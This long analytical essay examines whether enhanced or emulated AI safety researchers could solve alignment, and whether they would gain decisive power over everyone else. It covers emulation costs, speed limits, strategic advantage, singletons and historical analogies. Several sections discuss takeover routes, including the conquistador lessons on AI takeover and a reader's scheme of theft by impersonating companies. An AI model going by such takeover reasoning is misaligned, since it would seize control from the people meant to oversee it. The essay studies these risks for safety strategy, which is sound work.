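# Enhanced or Emulated AI Safety Researchers as a Small Group with Decisive Power

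## The proposal to enhance or emulate safety researchers

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. Some of the people who worry most about AI doubt that today's researchers can finish this work before someone builds a system far more capable than any human, and a few of them have proposed enhancing or emulating researchers. One version would raise the intelligence of living people, or of their children, by biological means. The other would copy the brains of chosen researchers into software, which could run faster than a brain and in many copies at once. If either version worked, a small group would have abilities that nobody else had. This raises the questions of whether the group could then solve alignment and how much power it would hold over everyone else in the meantime.

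### Why unaided researchers might fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most pessimistic case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has worked on alignment since about 2003. They think the alignment problem probably has a solution, but worry that human researchers cannot reliably tell when they have found it. Alchemists believed they were close to turning lead into gold, and could not tell from how the belief felt that they were wrong. In most fields such mistakes do little lasting damage, because experiments eventually correct them and a new generation moves on. A machine much smarter than its makers might kill everyone before the mistake could be corrected, so on this view the theory has to be right before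 the first real test.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject handing the research to AI systems, because a system that could solve a problem too hard for the best human scientists would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and nobody would know how to check its answer. A comment under the strategy update from MIRI (2024) quotes Yudkowsky as saying he no longer believes that thirty to fifty years of hard work would get the present civilization to alignment: "You'd need intelligence augmentation first."

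Another reader of the MIRI update disagreed, estimating that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment and that many of them started from similar assumptions. Physicists of the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, and special relativity followed quickly once Einstein dropped that assumption. The reader is right that a few failures by like-minded people don't show that a problem exceeds human ability. But they don't show that humans can solve it either, and the case for enhancement needs only a decent chance that unaided work will be too slow.

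### What each route would change about a mind

Whole brain emulation means creating software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Technicians would preserve the brain, cut it into thin slices and scan them, which destroys the original. The scans would have to record the neurons, their connections and probably some of the molecules that determine how each connection behaves. Researchers would then turn the scans into a mathematical model of how every neuron responds to its inputs, and a computer would run the model. The running copy is called an "emulation", or an "upload" by many writers.

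An emulation starts out with the abilities, memories and character of the person it copies. Its advantages over that person come from being software. It thinks faster on faster hardware, and its speed-up factor is the number of years of thinking it does in one calendar year. An operator can also copy it, turning one gifted researcher into a whole department, or save it when it is working well and restart it from that point.

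Biological enhancement would make a researcher more able, but an enhanced researcher couldn't be copied or run faster than real time. The main methods work before birth. In embryo selection, a clinic reads the genomes of several embryos and implants the one whose genes predict the highest score on some trait. Gene editing changes the DNA itself. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) reports that some families are already buying a potential genetic advantage for their children. The effects that would matter for alignment require much stronger methods. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (TsviBT, 2025) surveys the candidates and judges several of them plausibly feasible within two decades. It identifies the bottleneck as getting an engineered cell into the right epigenetic state (the chemical marks that control which genes are active) so that it can grow into a healthy baby.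 Because that baby would then have to grow up, the first people born from a strong method that worked in 2035 would start research careers around 2060.

Brain implants would avoid that wait, since they work in adults, but even supporters of enhancement are cautious about them. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* that a screen already delivers information about as fast as the brain can use it. An implant would have to do something harder, such as loading a skill directly, and neuroscientists are far from knowing how the brain stores skills.

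### Salamon and Shulman's case for emulation

Anna Salamon gave an early statement of the emulation version in a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. Both were on the staff of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. AGI-11's *Schedule* (2011) lists the talk for 4 August 2011, in a workshop on the ethics of advanced artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The transcript was not public until MIRI (2014) released it with the video and slides.

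Salamon's *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* argues that society could prepare for emulations of human beings because they are fairly well understood and have more or less human values, while nobody has experience with the motives of an artificial mind. The abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, suggests that psychologists could help select whom to emulate, and economists could design institutions that give the emulations good incentives. Many copies of fast emulations could monitor later, less human AI systems. They would also have a great deal of thinking time for each unit of computing power, which should push them towards understanding AI in theory instead of building it by brute force.

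Salamon then considered races between projects. If the leading project achieved emulation a few years before its nearest rival and ran its researchers a thousand times faster than biological humans, each year of its lead would give them a thousand years to think about safety.

In the talk, Salamon called emulation an unstable state, because emulated researchers could invent AGI faster than human ones, and because a "clan" of copies of one person could take over by economic means or by hacking. Some of the safety measures involved testing a mind, resetting it and testing it again. This gives the operator an unusual degree of control over the mind, and Salamon allowed that moral objections might rule such methods out. Salamon was most uncertain about whether emulation could come first at all. It needs computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in any of the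 three also speeds up AI modelled on the brain, so a campaign to speed up emulation might also speed up the AI it was supposed to precede.

### Davidad's plan for uploads before 2040

Discussions of emulation long assumed that it was a distant prospect. According to the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), as many people came to expect AGI sooner, some began to ask whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation too. The institute, a nonprofit that backs ambitious technologies, gathered about thirty researchers near Oxford in May 2023 to find out. According to its report, the strategy depends on AGI not arriving extremely soon, on money and effort being able to speed up emulation considerably, and on the rush not creating new risks.

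One of the speakers was David Dalrymple, known as davidad, who had earlier led a project on the nervous system of a tiny worm. Davidad described the resulting proposal as the first concrete plan they had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, "given unlimited funding". That autumn davidad discussed it with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and the forum user jacobjacob in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023). Jacobjacob explained the plan's appeal there. Most plans try either to slow AI down or to make alignment researchers more productive, while davidad's would run the researchers faster without otherwise changing them. It resembles OpenAI's proposal at the time to build an automated alignment scientist, except that a copied human might be easier to trust than a language model.

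The difficulty is that a scan may have to identify the proteins in brain cells, which the cells' shapes may not reveal. Davidad (David Dalrymple) argues that people react too quickly for thinking to depend on slow chemistry, so it must depend on the synapses (the junctions between neurons) and on electrical activity across cell membranes. Proteins in those membranes govern both, and probably dozens of kinds matter. The plan in his *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines* (2023) therefore uses fluorescent markers to tag the proteins and expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its details. Machines would slice the brain and image the slices in parallel. AI would help fill in the model's parameters, and researchers would check the method on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a dish.

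In the dialogue, davidad also estimates the cost of imaging a human brain and spinal cord, which occupy about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expanding the tissue by a factor of 11 in each direction brings that to about 1.9 cubic metres. One microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres per second, so the job takes 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds. Finishing in ten years, or about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, would require about 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each. (Davidad's earlier figure was about $100 billion.) The alternative is a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Assuming a tenfold improvement on present speeds, davidad estimates that the work would take 3,000 years with one beamline or ten years with 300, which would cost $3 billion at $10 million each.

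The cheaper version uses X-rays, which can distinguish very few kinds of tag, so it works only if the size and shape of a synapse are enough to predict which proteins it contains, which davidad doubts. The forty-fold difference in price therefore depends on an open question in biology. Both figures leave out research and running costs, and the dialogue elsewhere mentions about $500 billion over fifteen years for the whole project. Mass production would make the microscopes cheaper. If the price of each fell by a fifth with every doubling of output, the last batch would cost about 1.4% as much as the first. Even so, only a government, a very large company or a group of them could pay for the microscope version. One participant pictured an international consortium with ten to a hundred sites. The emulated researchers would depend on a large sponsor to create them, and probably to provide their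 computers as well.

The main obstacle may be technical rather than financial. Davidad gave about a 70% chance that membrane proteins would hold up the project. Another participant was more worried that researchers would fail to close the loop between living tissue, scan and simulation, and would end up adjusting parameters until a bad model fitted the data. A reader objected that the argument from fast reactions covers tasks that take three seconds, whereas research takes much longer and may depend on slower changes in the synapses. The dialogue lists as an open question whether an upload might be like the patient H.M., who could not form new memories. Such an upload would be of little use as a researcher, however fast it ran. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes the same limitation in the fruit-fly brain model that Eon Systems ran in March 2026.

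### The turn towards stopping AI first

MIRI turned to enhancement after giving up on other approaches. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the institute's main research push of the preceding years had "largely failed". In early 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication and seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. According to the announcement's footnotes on the purpose of the halt, Soares and Yudkowsky both thought that humanity should stop attempting alignment at its present level of ability, pursue cognitive enhancement, for instance through uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Soares added that regulators would struggle to judge when it had become safe to resume work on AI, whereas emulation or enhancement carries lower risks and has clearer signs of success.

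By the time of the book, the emphasis was on biology. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a call for collaborators in biotechnology, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice their own blind spots well enough to get alignment right on the first try. They call humans "pre-aligned" because people share basic motives and have some chance of telling who among them is kind. Even if enhanced people failed at alignment, they might write better treaties, or advance medicine and science so quickly that there would be less reason to rush towards AI.

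This plan differs from Salamon's in speed and size. Salamon imagined a project that gets ahead in a race and uses its lead. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that enhanced researchers could not win a race against the AI industry, and that there would need to be many of them, working for years or decades. The race would therefore have to stop first. An enforced halt would strengthen the group's position by removing the AI systems that might outstrip it, but governments would already be policing the field and would have strong reason to watch the group closely.

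Yudkowsky and Soares call it "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab. They expect the danger to be manageable if the people chosen are visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution. They give little argument for this expectation.

### From a cognitive lead to control

Whether enhanced or emulated researchers would end up with power over everyone else depends on a chain of four claims:

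1. The group gets a large cognitive lead, by thinking faster, in greater numbers or better than anyone else.
2. The lead holds, both against other people, who may copy the technology, and against AI systems.
3. The lead converts into control over things outside the group, such as money, computers, weapons or governments.
4. The group's good intentions limit how it uses that control, or fail to.

Enhanced or emulated researchers might not gain a lasting lead, turn it into control, or use that control well. Researchers who do a thousand years of thinking in one calendar year have an enormous lead, but may still control nothing if someone else can switch off the machines they run on. Supporters of the idea disagree about which of these steps would work. Salamon thought that a clan of copies could turn its lead into a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that any human lead would last against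 unrestrained AI, and compare enhanced people trying to keep up with it to cyborg horses built in 1908 to race the Model T. Both plans rely heavily on choosing people with good intentions. Salamon told the audience in 2011 that emulations would have human values, then added that this had its downsides and showed a picture of soldiers marching.

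## What counts as a decisive strategic advantage

Salamon warned that a clan of copies could take over, but a takeover can mean anything from dominating a market to ruling the world. The usual term for the extreme case is "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom says a project has this advantage if its technology and other assets are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He treats whether the project would actually take over as a separate question.

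A group can be cleverer than everyone else without having much influence, have great influence without being able to dominate, and be able to dominate without doing it. The early history of the atomic bomb illustrates all three cases. The physicists at Los Alamos understood nuclear weapons better than anyone else, but they worked for the US military, which answered to the president. A few physicists had great influence. Leo Szilard, for example, got Albert Einstein to sign a letter urging President Franklin Roosevelt to look into the bomb. But even they couldn't decide how the government would use it. From 1945 the US government may have been able to dominate the world, but it didn't try.

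Great ability may also give nobody an advantage if many owners share it. In *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for an online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace (2014) points out that the copies of an AI system might together outdo the rest of humanity while working for different parties all over the world. New technologies usually spread among many owners, and emulations might too. If fifty companies each ran copies of the same brilliant researcher, the copies could do most of the world's research without putting any company far ahead of the others.

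Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a stricter definition. The holder must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and must plausibly have the political will to do so. For example, a bioweapon that would kill 99% of humanity and spare a few immune people could give a terrorist group a decisive advantage but not a democracy, because only the terrorists might use it. The technology requirement is useful because an observer could check whether it is met, which is harder with a vague idea like world domination. The requirement of will is less helpful for judging safety researchers. A group chosen for its good character would lack a decisive advantage by definition, because nobody expected it to use one, and this would rule out asking whether its character would survive having that much power.

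A group might also be extremely dangerous without being able to rule anyone. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) defines a major strategic advantage for an AI system as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning serious harm on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. A system might need only one "crucial capability" for this, such as skill in biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people, and could be unremarkable at everything else. How much skill it would need depends on how good the world's defences are.

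Sotala notes that a person of ordinary intelligence who controls a nuclear power's arsenal could already start a third world war. A group of emulated researchers with a major strategic advantage would therefore be about as dangerous as a nuclear state. The group and other states could threaten each other, but the group would not control them. Sotala adds that an AI system with rivals may have reason to act even when it is unlikely to succeed, if waiting would further reduce its chances. The same would apply to a group of people who were about to lose their lead.

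### What a singleton would be

If a group used a decisive advantage to take control of the world, it would create what Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

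The idea of a singleton is much broader than world government in the ordinary sense. A democratic world republic could be one, and so could a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a "transcending upload", a copied human mind enhanced to superintelligence. Even a moral code could be one. If a code requires its followers to favour one another, and they can tell who else follows it, then once enough people have joined, the rest may find it in their interest to join too, until everyone has. Bostrom counts such a code as a singleton if it is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world, although nobody is in charge. A singleton can also contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine might run one by enforcing a few background rules so discreetly that its inhabitants hardly noticed.

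Either a decisive strategic advantage or a singleton can therefore exist without the other. A group with the advantage might leave the world as it is, or set up an elected world government and retire. The world might also form a singleton by treaty, or because its cultures came to share values, even if no one could have imposed it.

Bostrom thinks a good singleton would solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. It could end arms races, which are costly even when they don't lead to war. It could prevent a race to colonise space, in which competitors would burn up resources they might have shared, according to a model by the economist Robin Hanson. It could change which traits spread if evolution were pushing populations towards a terrible future. It could also stop any state, elite or individual from gaining a decisive technological lead and using it against everyone else.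 This last benefit is the most relevant to enhanced researchers, because their lead might itself produce a singleton. However, one formed beforehand could distribute the gains more fairly.

The main argument against a singleton is that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation does too. When a single state adopts a ruinous economic system, some of its people can emigrate, other states can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to countries that are doing better. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance and mind control it might last forever. Even a tolerable singleton might add a costly layer of bureaucracy, and trying to create one by force could start a terrible war.

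Bostrom still thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. This trend is fairly weak evidence, since it hasn't yet produced a world body with either of the two powers. Reliable lie detection might make central control easier, although cryptography could make it harder.

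### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union built a bomb 49 months later. Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that the country may have had a decisive military advantage during those years, or been able to get one. It could have built bombs as fast as possible, threatened any country that started a nuclear programme, and bombed that country's industry if the threat failed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the logic sound but says only psychos would have acted on it. The post also assumes that the United States would have won automatically.

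A reader in Grace's group doubted this. The Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The United States had only a few bombs in the first year, and its planes would have had to get past a good Soviet air force. Stalin, who cared little about casualties, might have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. Even after winning, the United States would have had to inspect laboratories and possible reactor sites around the world, including those of its allies, and stop every secret programme in time.

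These objections are strong. The monopoly was a major strategic advantage, but it lasted about four years, and making it decisive would probably have taken years of building bombs. Grace added that even if the country could have used the monopoly to dominate the world, a small group within it would have struggled to do so. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators.

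The United States also tried to use its monopoly as a bargaining chip in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, it would have given up its bombs, and a United Nations agency would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that no great power could block its own punishment. Stalin refused because he saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) reviewed the years from 1944 to 1951 and found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. But the Baruch Plan also needed the support of the Soviet Union, the country it would have restrained most. Safety researchers who sincerely offered to share their power could face the same suspicion.

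Bostrom gives several reasons why people hold back from using a decisive advantage. Most people won't bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state won't usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much. People also follow moral rules and social roles, and they know that revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred take power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty could do the same to the remaining twenty-five, so each of the original hundred has some reason to leave the old rules alone. Using the advantage may also do more harm than people can bear. According to Pimpale, the idea of a preventive war never got past a strategy exercise. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president after the US nuclear monopoly had ended, objected that "there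 just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

Some of these restraints weaken as the advantage grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that the United States and China could agree in advance to share the benefits of superintelligence, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them had won, risk aversion would no longer give it a reason to share. Taking power could also become less harmful. Bostrom imagines a country so advanced that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone. And researchers who believe that everyone will die if they do nothing may accept poor odds of success.

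Since 1949, anyone trying to dominate the world has had to worry about nuclear retaliation. Pimpale argues that no advantage is decisive unless it defeats this threat. The attacker would need rivals whose leaders couldn't or wouldn't strike back, a way to destroy their weapons first, or enough protection from the damage or indifference to it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a dispute over whether superintelligence could provide any of this. Some analysts fear it could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a leak-proof missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would work even against superintelligence, while others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

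Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing what a superintelligence could do may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Emulated researchers would be less mysterious, because they would be human minds with more time to think. To find submarines, they would probably still need to build sensors and test them at sea, which takes calendar time no matter how fast they think.

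### How much more productive a small group would have to be

In a guest contribution to Grace's notes, alignment researcher Paul Christiano started from the way technologies normally spread. A small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its edge is large enough to make up for its size. The group usually does best to sell or lease its inventions, because they are more useful when more people can use them. In wartime, a group might want to keep a technology from the enemy, but even then it would share the technology with allies, leaving at most a handful of competing factions.

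Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. If the team spent that budget each year, this gain would raise its annual output to $10 trillion, about an eighth of the world's output of roughly $80 trillion at the time. Christiano later called this a "modest fraction". Matching the world's output would take an 80,000-fold gain. A 1,000-fold gain would raise the team's output to $1 trillion a year, which Christiano noted would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

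A larger budget reduces the gain required. Davidad's uploading project would cost about $500 billion over fifteen years, or around $33 billion a year. If its sponsors kept spending at that rate once the emulations were running, a 300-fold gain would bring their output to $10 trillion. Salamon's thousandfold speed-up is larger than that, but it would speed up only the thinking, and a productive enterprise also has to pay for materials, machines and experiments, and wait for them. The $33 billion would also belong to a government or a consortium, which might have different plans for the results than the researchers do.

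Another reader, diegocaleiro, replied that a project could dominate the world without outproducing it. It might need to overpower only a well-chosen part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. It could also eventually own most of the world's wealth by stealing faster than the world economy grew. One method would be to copy a company's signatures, bank accounts and online presence until the thief had effectively become the company. As an example, diegocaleiro gave the Italian mafia, which combines theft with legitimate business and disrupts the police from within.

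Christiano answered that this works only if the group is better at theft than the rest of the world. Governments would be more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than to let it rob everyone else. Surprise could change that, because an unprepared world might do badly in an all-out conflict with a sophisticated AI. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might also end up with 90% if its kind of research became far more valuable overnight. But Christiano expected the world to be better prepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible. Emulation should give even more warning, since Bostrom expects its key breakthrough to follow a clear series of steady advances.

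Persuasion could take far fewer resources than production or theft. Einstein's letter required almost none and helped start one of the largest research projects in history, but it didn't put Szilard or Einstein in charge of that project. To dominate by persuasion, a group would have to keep persuading governments after those governments had the weapons and no longer needed the group.

### Cortés and Pizarro

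The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the best-known cases of a small force defeating a vastly larger one. *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025) says Hernán Cortés began with about 400 soldiers against a Mexican empire of about six million people, and Francisco Pizarro started in Peru with about 180. Both men later had more than 1,000. In a March 2020 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo used these conquests, along with Afonso de Albuquerque's capture of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, to challenge the idea that an AI system would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over.

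In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes the Spaniards' technological lead as real but far from godlike. The Spaniards fought mostly with swords because their guns took two minutes to reload. Many swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and they came close to being wiped out several times. Kokotajlo thinks their other advantage was experience. They had learned from earlier conquests how to make alliances, when to break their word and what they could gain by seizing an emperor, while the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with people like the Spaniards.

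On this account, conquerors win largely by convincing people to obey. They don't have to beat everyone at once, because each victory brings in allies who help win the next. Kokotajlo says native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. If 1,000 Spaniards were the other 2%, they fought alongside about 49,000 allies, so the conquest looks more like a war among the peoples of Mexico, with the Spaniards leading one side.

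Those allies had aims of their own. As a reader of the talk pointed out, many native peoples were hostile to one another and wanted help against the strongest power nearby. The Tlaxcala, for example, had a favoured status after the conquest. For years the Spaniards ruled through local elites and existing systems of tribute, and they took an extremely long time to establish direct control. In Grace's reading group, Kokotajlo accepted that the Spaniards had plenty of local help and answered that an AI system could get such help too. That is a fair reply about how a takeover might happen, but it also means that a few hundred men didn't defeat millions by themselves.

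Disease is the other main objection. Smallpox and other Old World diseases devastated the native populations, and critics of the essay thought this mattered much more than technology or cunning. Kokotajlo replied that disease can't have reduced the empires' strength by more than about 90%, and that it gave the Portuguese no help in Asia. Six million people against 400 soldiers is a ratio of 15,000 to 1, so a 90% reduction would still leave 1,500 to 1. In the critics' favour, losing that many people might destroy a society's ability to organise itself and leave it with a thousandth of its former strength. The ratio would then be 15 to 1, which Cortés's allies could more than make up. Kokotajlo also cautioned that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew this caveat after reading three histories of the conquests.

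The conquests show that a group can start with a tiny share of the world's resources and end up in control. They give less support to the idea that thinking speed alone would be enough, because the Spaniards had practical experience that no emulated researcher would begin with. Kokotajlo thinks Japan's technological disadvantage in the 1850s was at least as large as that of the American empires. But the Japanese matched the Western powers in diplomacy and strategy, and they modernised without being conquered. The governments facing an emulation project would be more like Japan than like the Aztecs, since they would have had years to watch the project being built and might have paid for it themselves.

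## How much faster emulated researchers could think, and at what cost

Unlike the conquistadors, emulated researchers would have much more time to think than their rivals. Salamon estimated this advantage using a lead of about four years, the length of the American nuclear monopoly. If the first project to achieve emulation had the same lead, and its researchers ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than biological humans, they would experience 400 to 4,000 years of subjective time (calendar time multiplied by the speed-up factor) before anyone caught up. The lower figure is roughly the age of modern science.

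Bostrom makes a similar argument in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Grace's notes on part of that chapter, he thinks emulation would extend the lead of whichever group developed it first, and might let that group build AI with little disturbance from others. If its emulated researchers ran at a hundred times human speed, a six-month lead would give them fifty subjective years. The group would then have less reason to cut corners on safety, which is one of the main dangers of a race.

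Bostrom also expects the transition from emulations to AI to be less explosive than a direct transition from humans to AI, because the AI would appear in a world that already had many fast minds. A smaller gap in ability should make the AI easier for those minds to control. But he is unsure whether emulation would make the world safer overall, since humanity would have to get through two dangerous transitions instead of one.

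Multiplying the lead by the speed-up factor gives the right answer only if the researchers never have to wait for anything and computers can run them that fast. Both assumptions look doubtful.

### Work that has to wait

Suppose a project would take ordinary researchers T years, and a share f of that time goes on things that faster thinking can't shorten, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. Emulated researchers with a speed-up factor of s would still spend fT years waiting, but would finish everything else in (1 − f)T/s years. Dividing T by the sum of the two gives their effective speed-up:

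1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. If s is 1,000 and f is 0.1, the denominator is 0.1 + 0.0009, and the effective speed-up is about 10. A four-year lead is then worth about 40 years of ordinary research instead of 4,000. Even faster emulations would hardly help, because the effective speed-up can never exceed 1/f, which is 10 here.

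The table shows how many years of ordinary research a group could complete during a four-year lead.

| Share of the work that waits | At 5 times human speed | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 19 | 201 | 364 |
| 10% | 14 | 37 | 40 |
| 30% | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| 50% | 7 | 8 | 8 |

The faster emulated researchers think, the more of their speed-up is lost to small delays. To keep even half of a thousandfold speed-up, the group could have only about a thousandth of its work held to ordinary human speed, or two hours of a 2,000-hour working year.

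Researchers working on pure theory would wait the least. Someone trying to define mathematically what it means for an AI system to accept correction mainly needs time, colleagues and somewhere to write. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the theory has to be correct before the first real test, much of the most important work may be of this kind. The share of work that has to wait could then be 1% or less, and the lead could still amount to centuries.

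However, much of today's alignment research is experimental. Researchers train a model, change something about the training, and measure how the model's behaviour differs. The speed of the chips limits how quickly a training run finishes, no matter how fast the researcher thinks. To someone running at a thousand times human speed, a one-day run would seem to last almost three years, and a one-minute test most of a day.

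Salamon thought emulated researchers would benefit from computers seeming slow to them. Yudkowsky jokes that under "Moore's Law of Mad Science", the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months as computers improve. Salamon suggested that this law would stop for emulations because they would speed up along with the computers. Computers would never seem to them to get faster, so they could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with. This would help with monitoring, but the same slowness would make those programs very tedious to study.

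Running the emulated researchers would also take computing power. Chips running emulations can't also be training test models, so a group with a fixed supply of chips would have to choose between more researchers and more experiments.

Dealing with people who think at human speed would also slow emulated researchers down. An hour's meeting with a sponsor would last about six weeks for a researcher running at a thousand times human speed. If outsiders had to check the group's results before it could act on them, they would work at human speed too, so a strict rule of outside review could remove most of the group's lead.

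The formula probably understates the lead somewhat, because it assumes that fast researchers would divide up their work as slow ones do. In the example where waiting makes up a tenth of the work, the emulations would be idle for about 99% of the calendar time. They could use that time to choose better experiments, plan many of them at once, or work on theory. But extra thought becomes less and less useful without new evidence, and a group that gave up experiments to preserve its speed would also have the least evidence that its theory was right.

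### What a computer would need to run one emulation

Salamon assumed the speed-up factor of 100 to 1,000, provided that hardware was plentiful. The best evidence on hardware comes from *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey. It describes a human-scale brain simulation that used 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI systems. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, depending on how often the simulated neurons fired. To run at a thousand times human speed, it would have to be 65,000 to 119,000 times faster.

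That simulation was also much simpler than an emulation would be. Each simulated neuron added up its inputs and fired when the total crossed a threshold. The team estimated the wiring from medical brain scans, which can't show individual synapses, so the model did not copy any particular person's memories or skills.

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory and the connections between chips have replaced raw processing power as the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain. They expect a biologically detailed model of a human brain to need an exascale computer (at least 10¹⁸ operations per second) just to run in real time.

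In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the forum user djbinder (2026) used these findings to estimate running costs. Djbinder's model has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. It divides each neuron into five compartments, with equations for the electrical currents in each, and lets each synapse weaken or strengthen briefly after use. Updating everything 10,000 times per simulated second requires 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, about 98% of them for synapses.

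An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations of the right kind per second, so the calculation alone would need about 200,000 H100s. Reading every synapse from memory at every step would raise the number to between 400,000 and a million.

Djbinder brings this down mainly by skipping unnecessary work. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of synapse updates change nothing. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it should be 10 to 50 times more efficient overall, even though it would use the chips less efficiently. Storing numbers less precisely saves about another factor of two. But djbinder also includes the slower synaptic changes that underlie learning, which the survey's estimate leaves out, and these roughly double both the calculation and the memory.

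After these adjustments, memory becomes the main constraint. The computer has to hold three to five petabytes describing the state of the synapses, whether or not they are active, and each H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes. Djbinder estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, the emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

### Why the first emulations might reach only five times human speed

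Spreading a brain over so many chips also limits how fast it can run. Each step of the simulation covers 100 microseconds of brain activity, and in djbinder's design all the chips have to finish one step before any of them starts the next. They have 100 microseconds to finish each step at human speed, 20 at five times human speed, and 10 at ten times.

With 20,000 chips, each would handle about 4.3 million neurons and need about 11 microseconds to calculate what those neurons do. At five times human speed, this would leave 9 microseconds for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, the calculation alone would take too long. Djbinder therefore puts the limit at about five times real time.

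Adding chips would shorten the calculation but not the time signals take to travel between chips. At a hundred times human speed, a whole step would last one microsecond, about as long as a round trip across the network. At Salamon's thousandfold speed-up, it would last a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels only 30 metres, less than the length of a data centre with tens of thousands of chips.

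This limit may be less strict than it looks. Signals between distant parts of a real brain take a millisecond or more, so the chips might not need to exchange them at every step. If they could exchange them every ten steps instead, the network would allow speeds about ten times higher. Purpose-built hardware might be faster still because it could put memory and processing close together. Zanichelli and colleagues mention progress on "neuromorphic" chips, which imitate the layout of the brain, and some existing systems approach human scale. A thousandfold speed-up isn't physically impossible, but it would need very different hardware from today's GPUs.

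### How firm the estimate is

Djbinder's figures are rough. Djbinder wrote the post with help from Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic AI model. According to a note at the top, the ideas are djbinder's own and djbinder edited the main text extensively, but the appendices are less polished and mostly written by Claude. Most of the hardware arithmetic is in one of those appendices.

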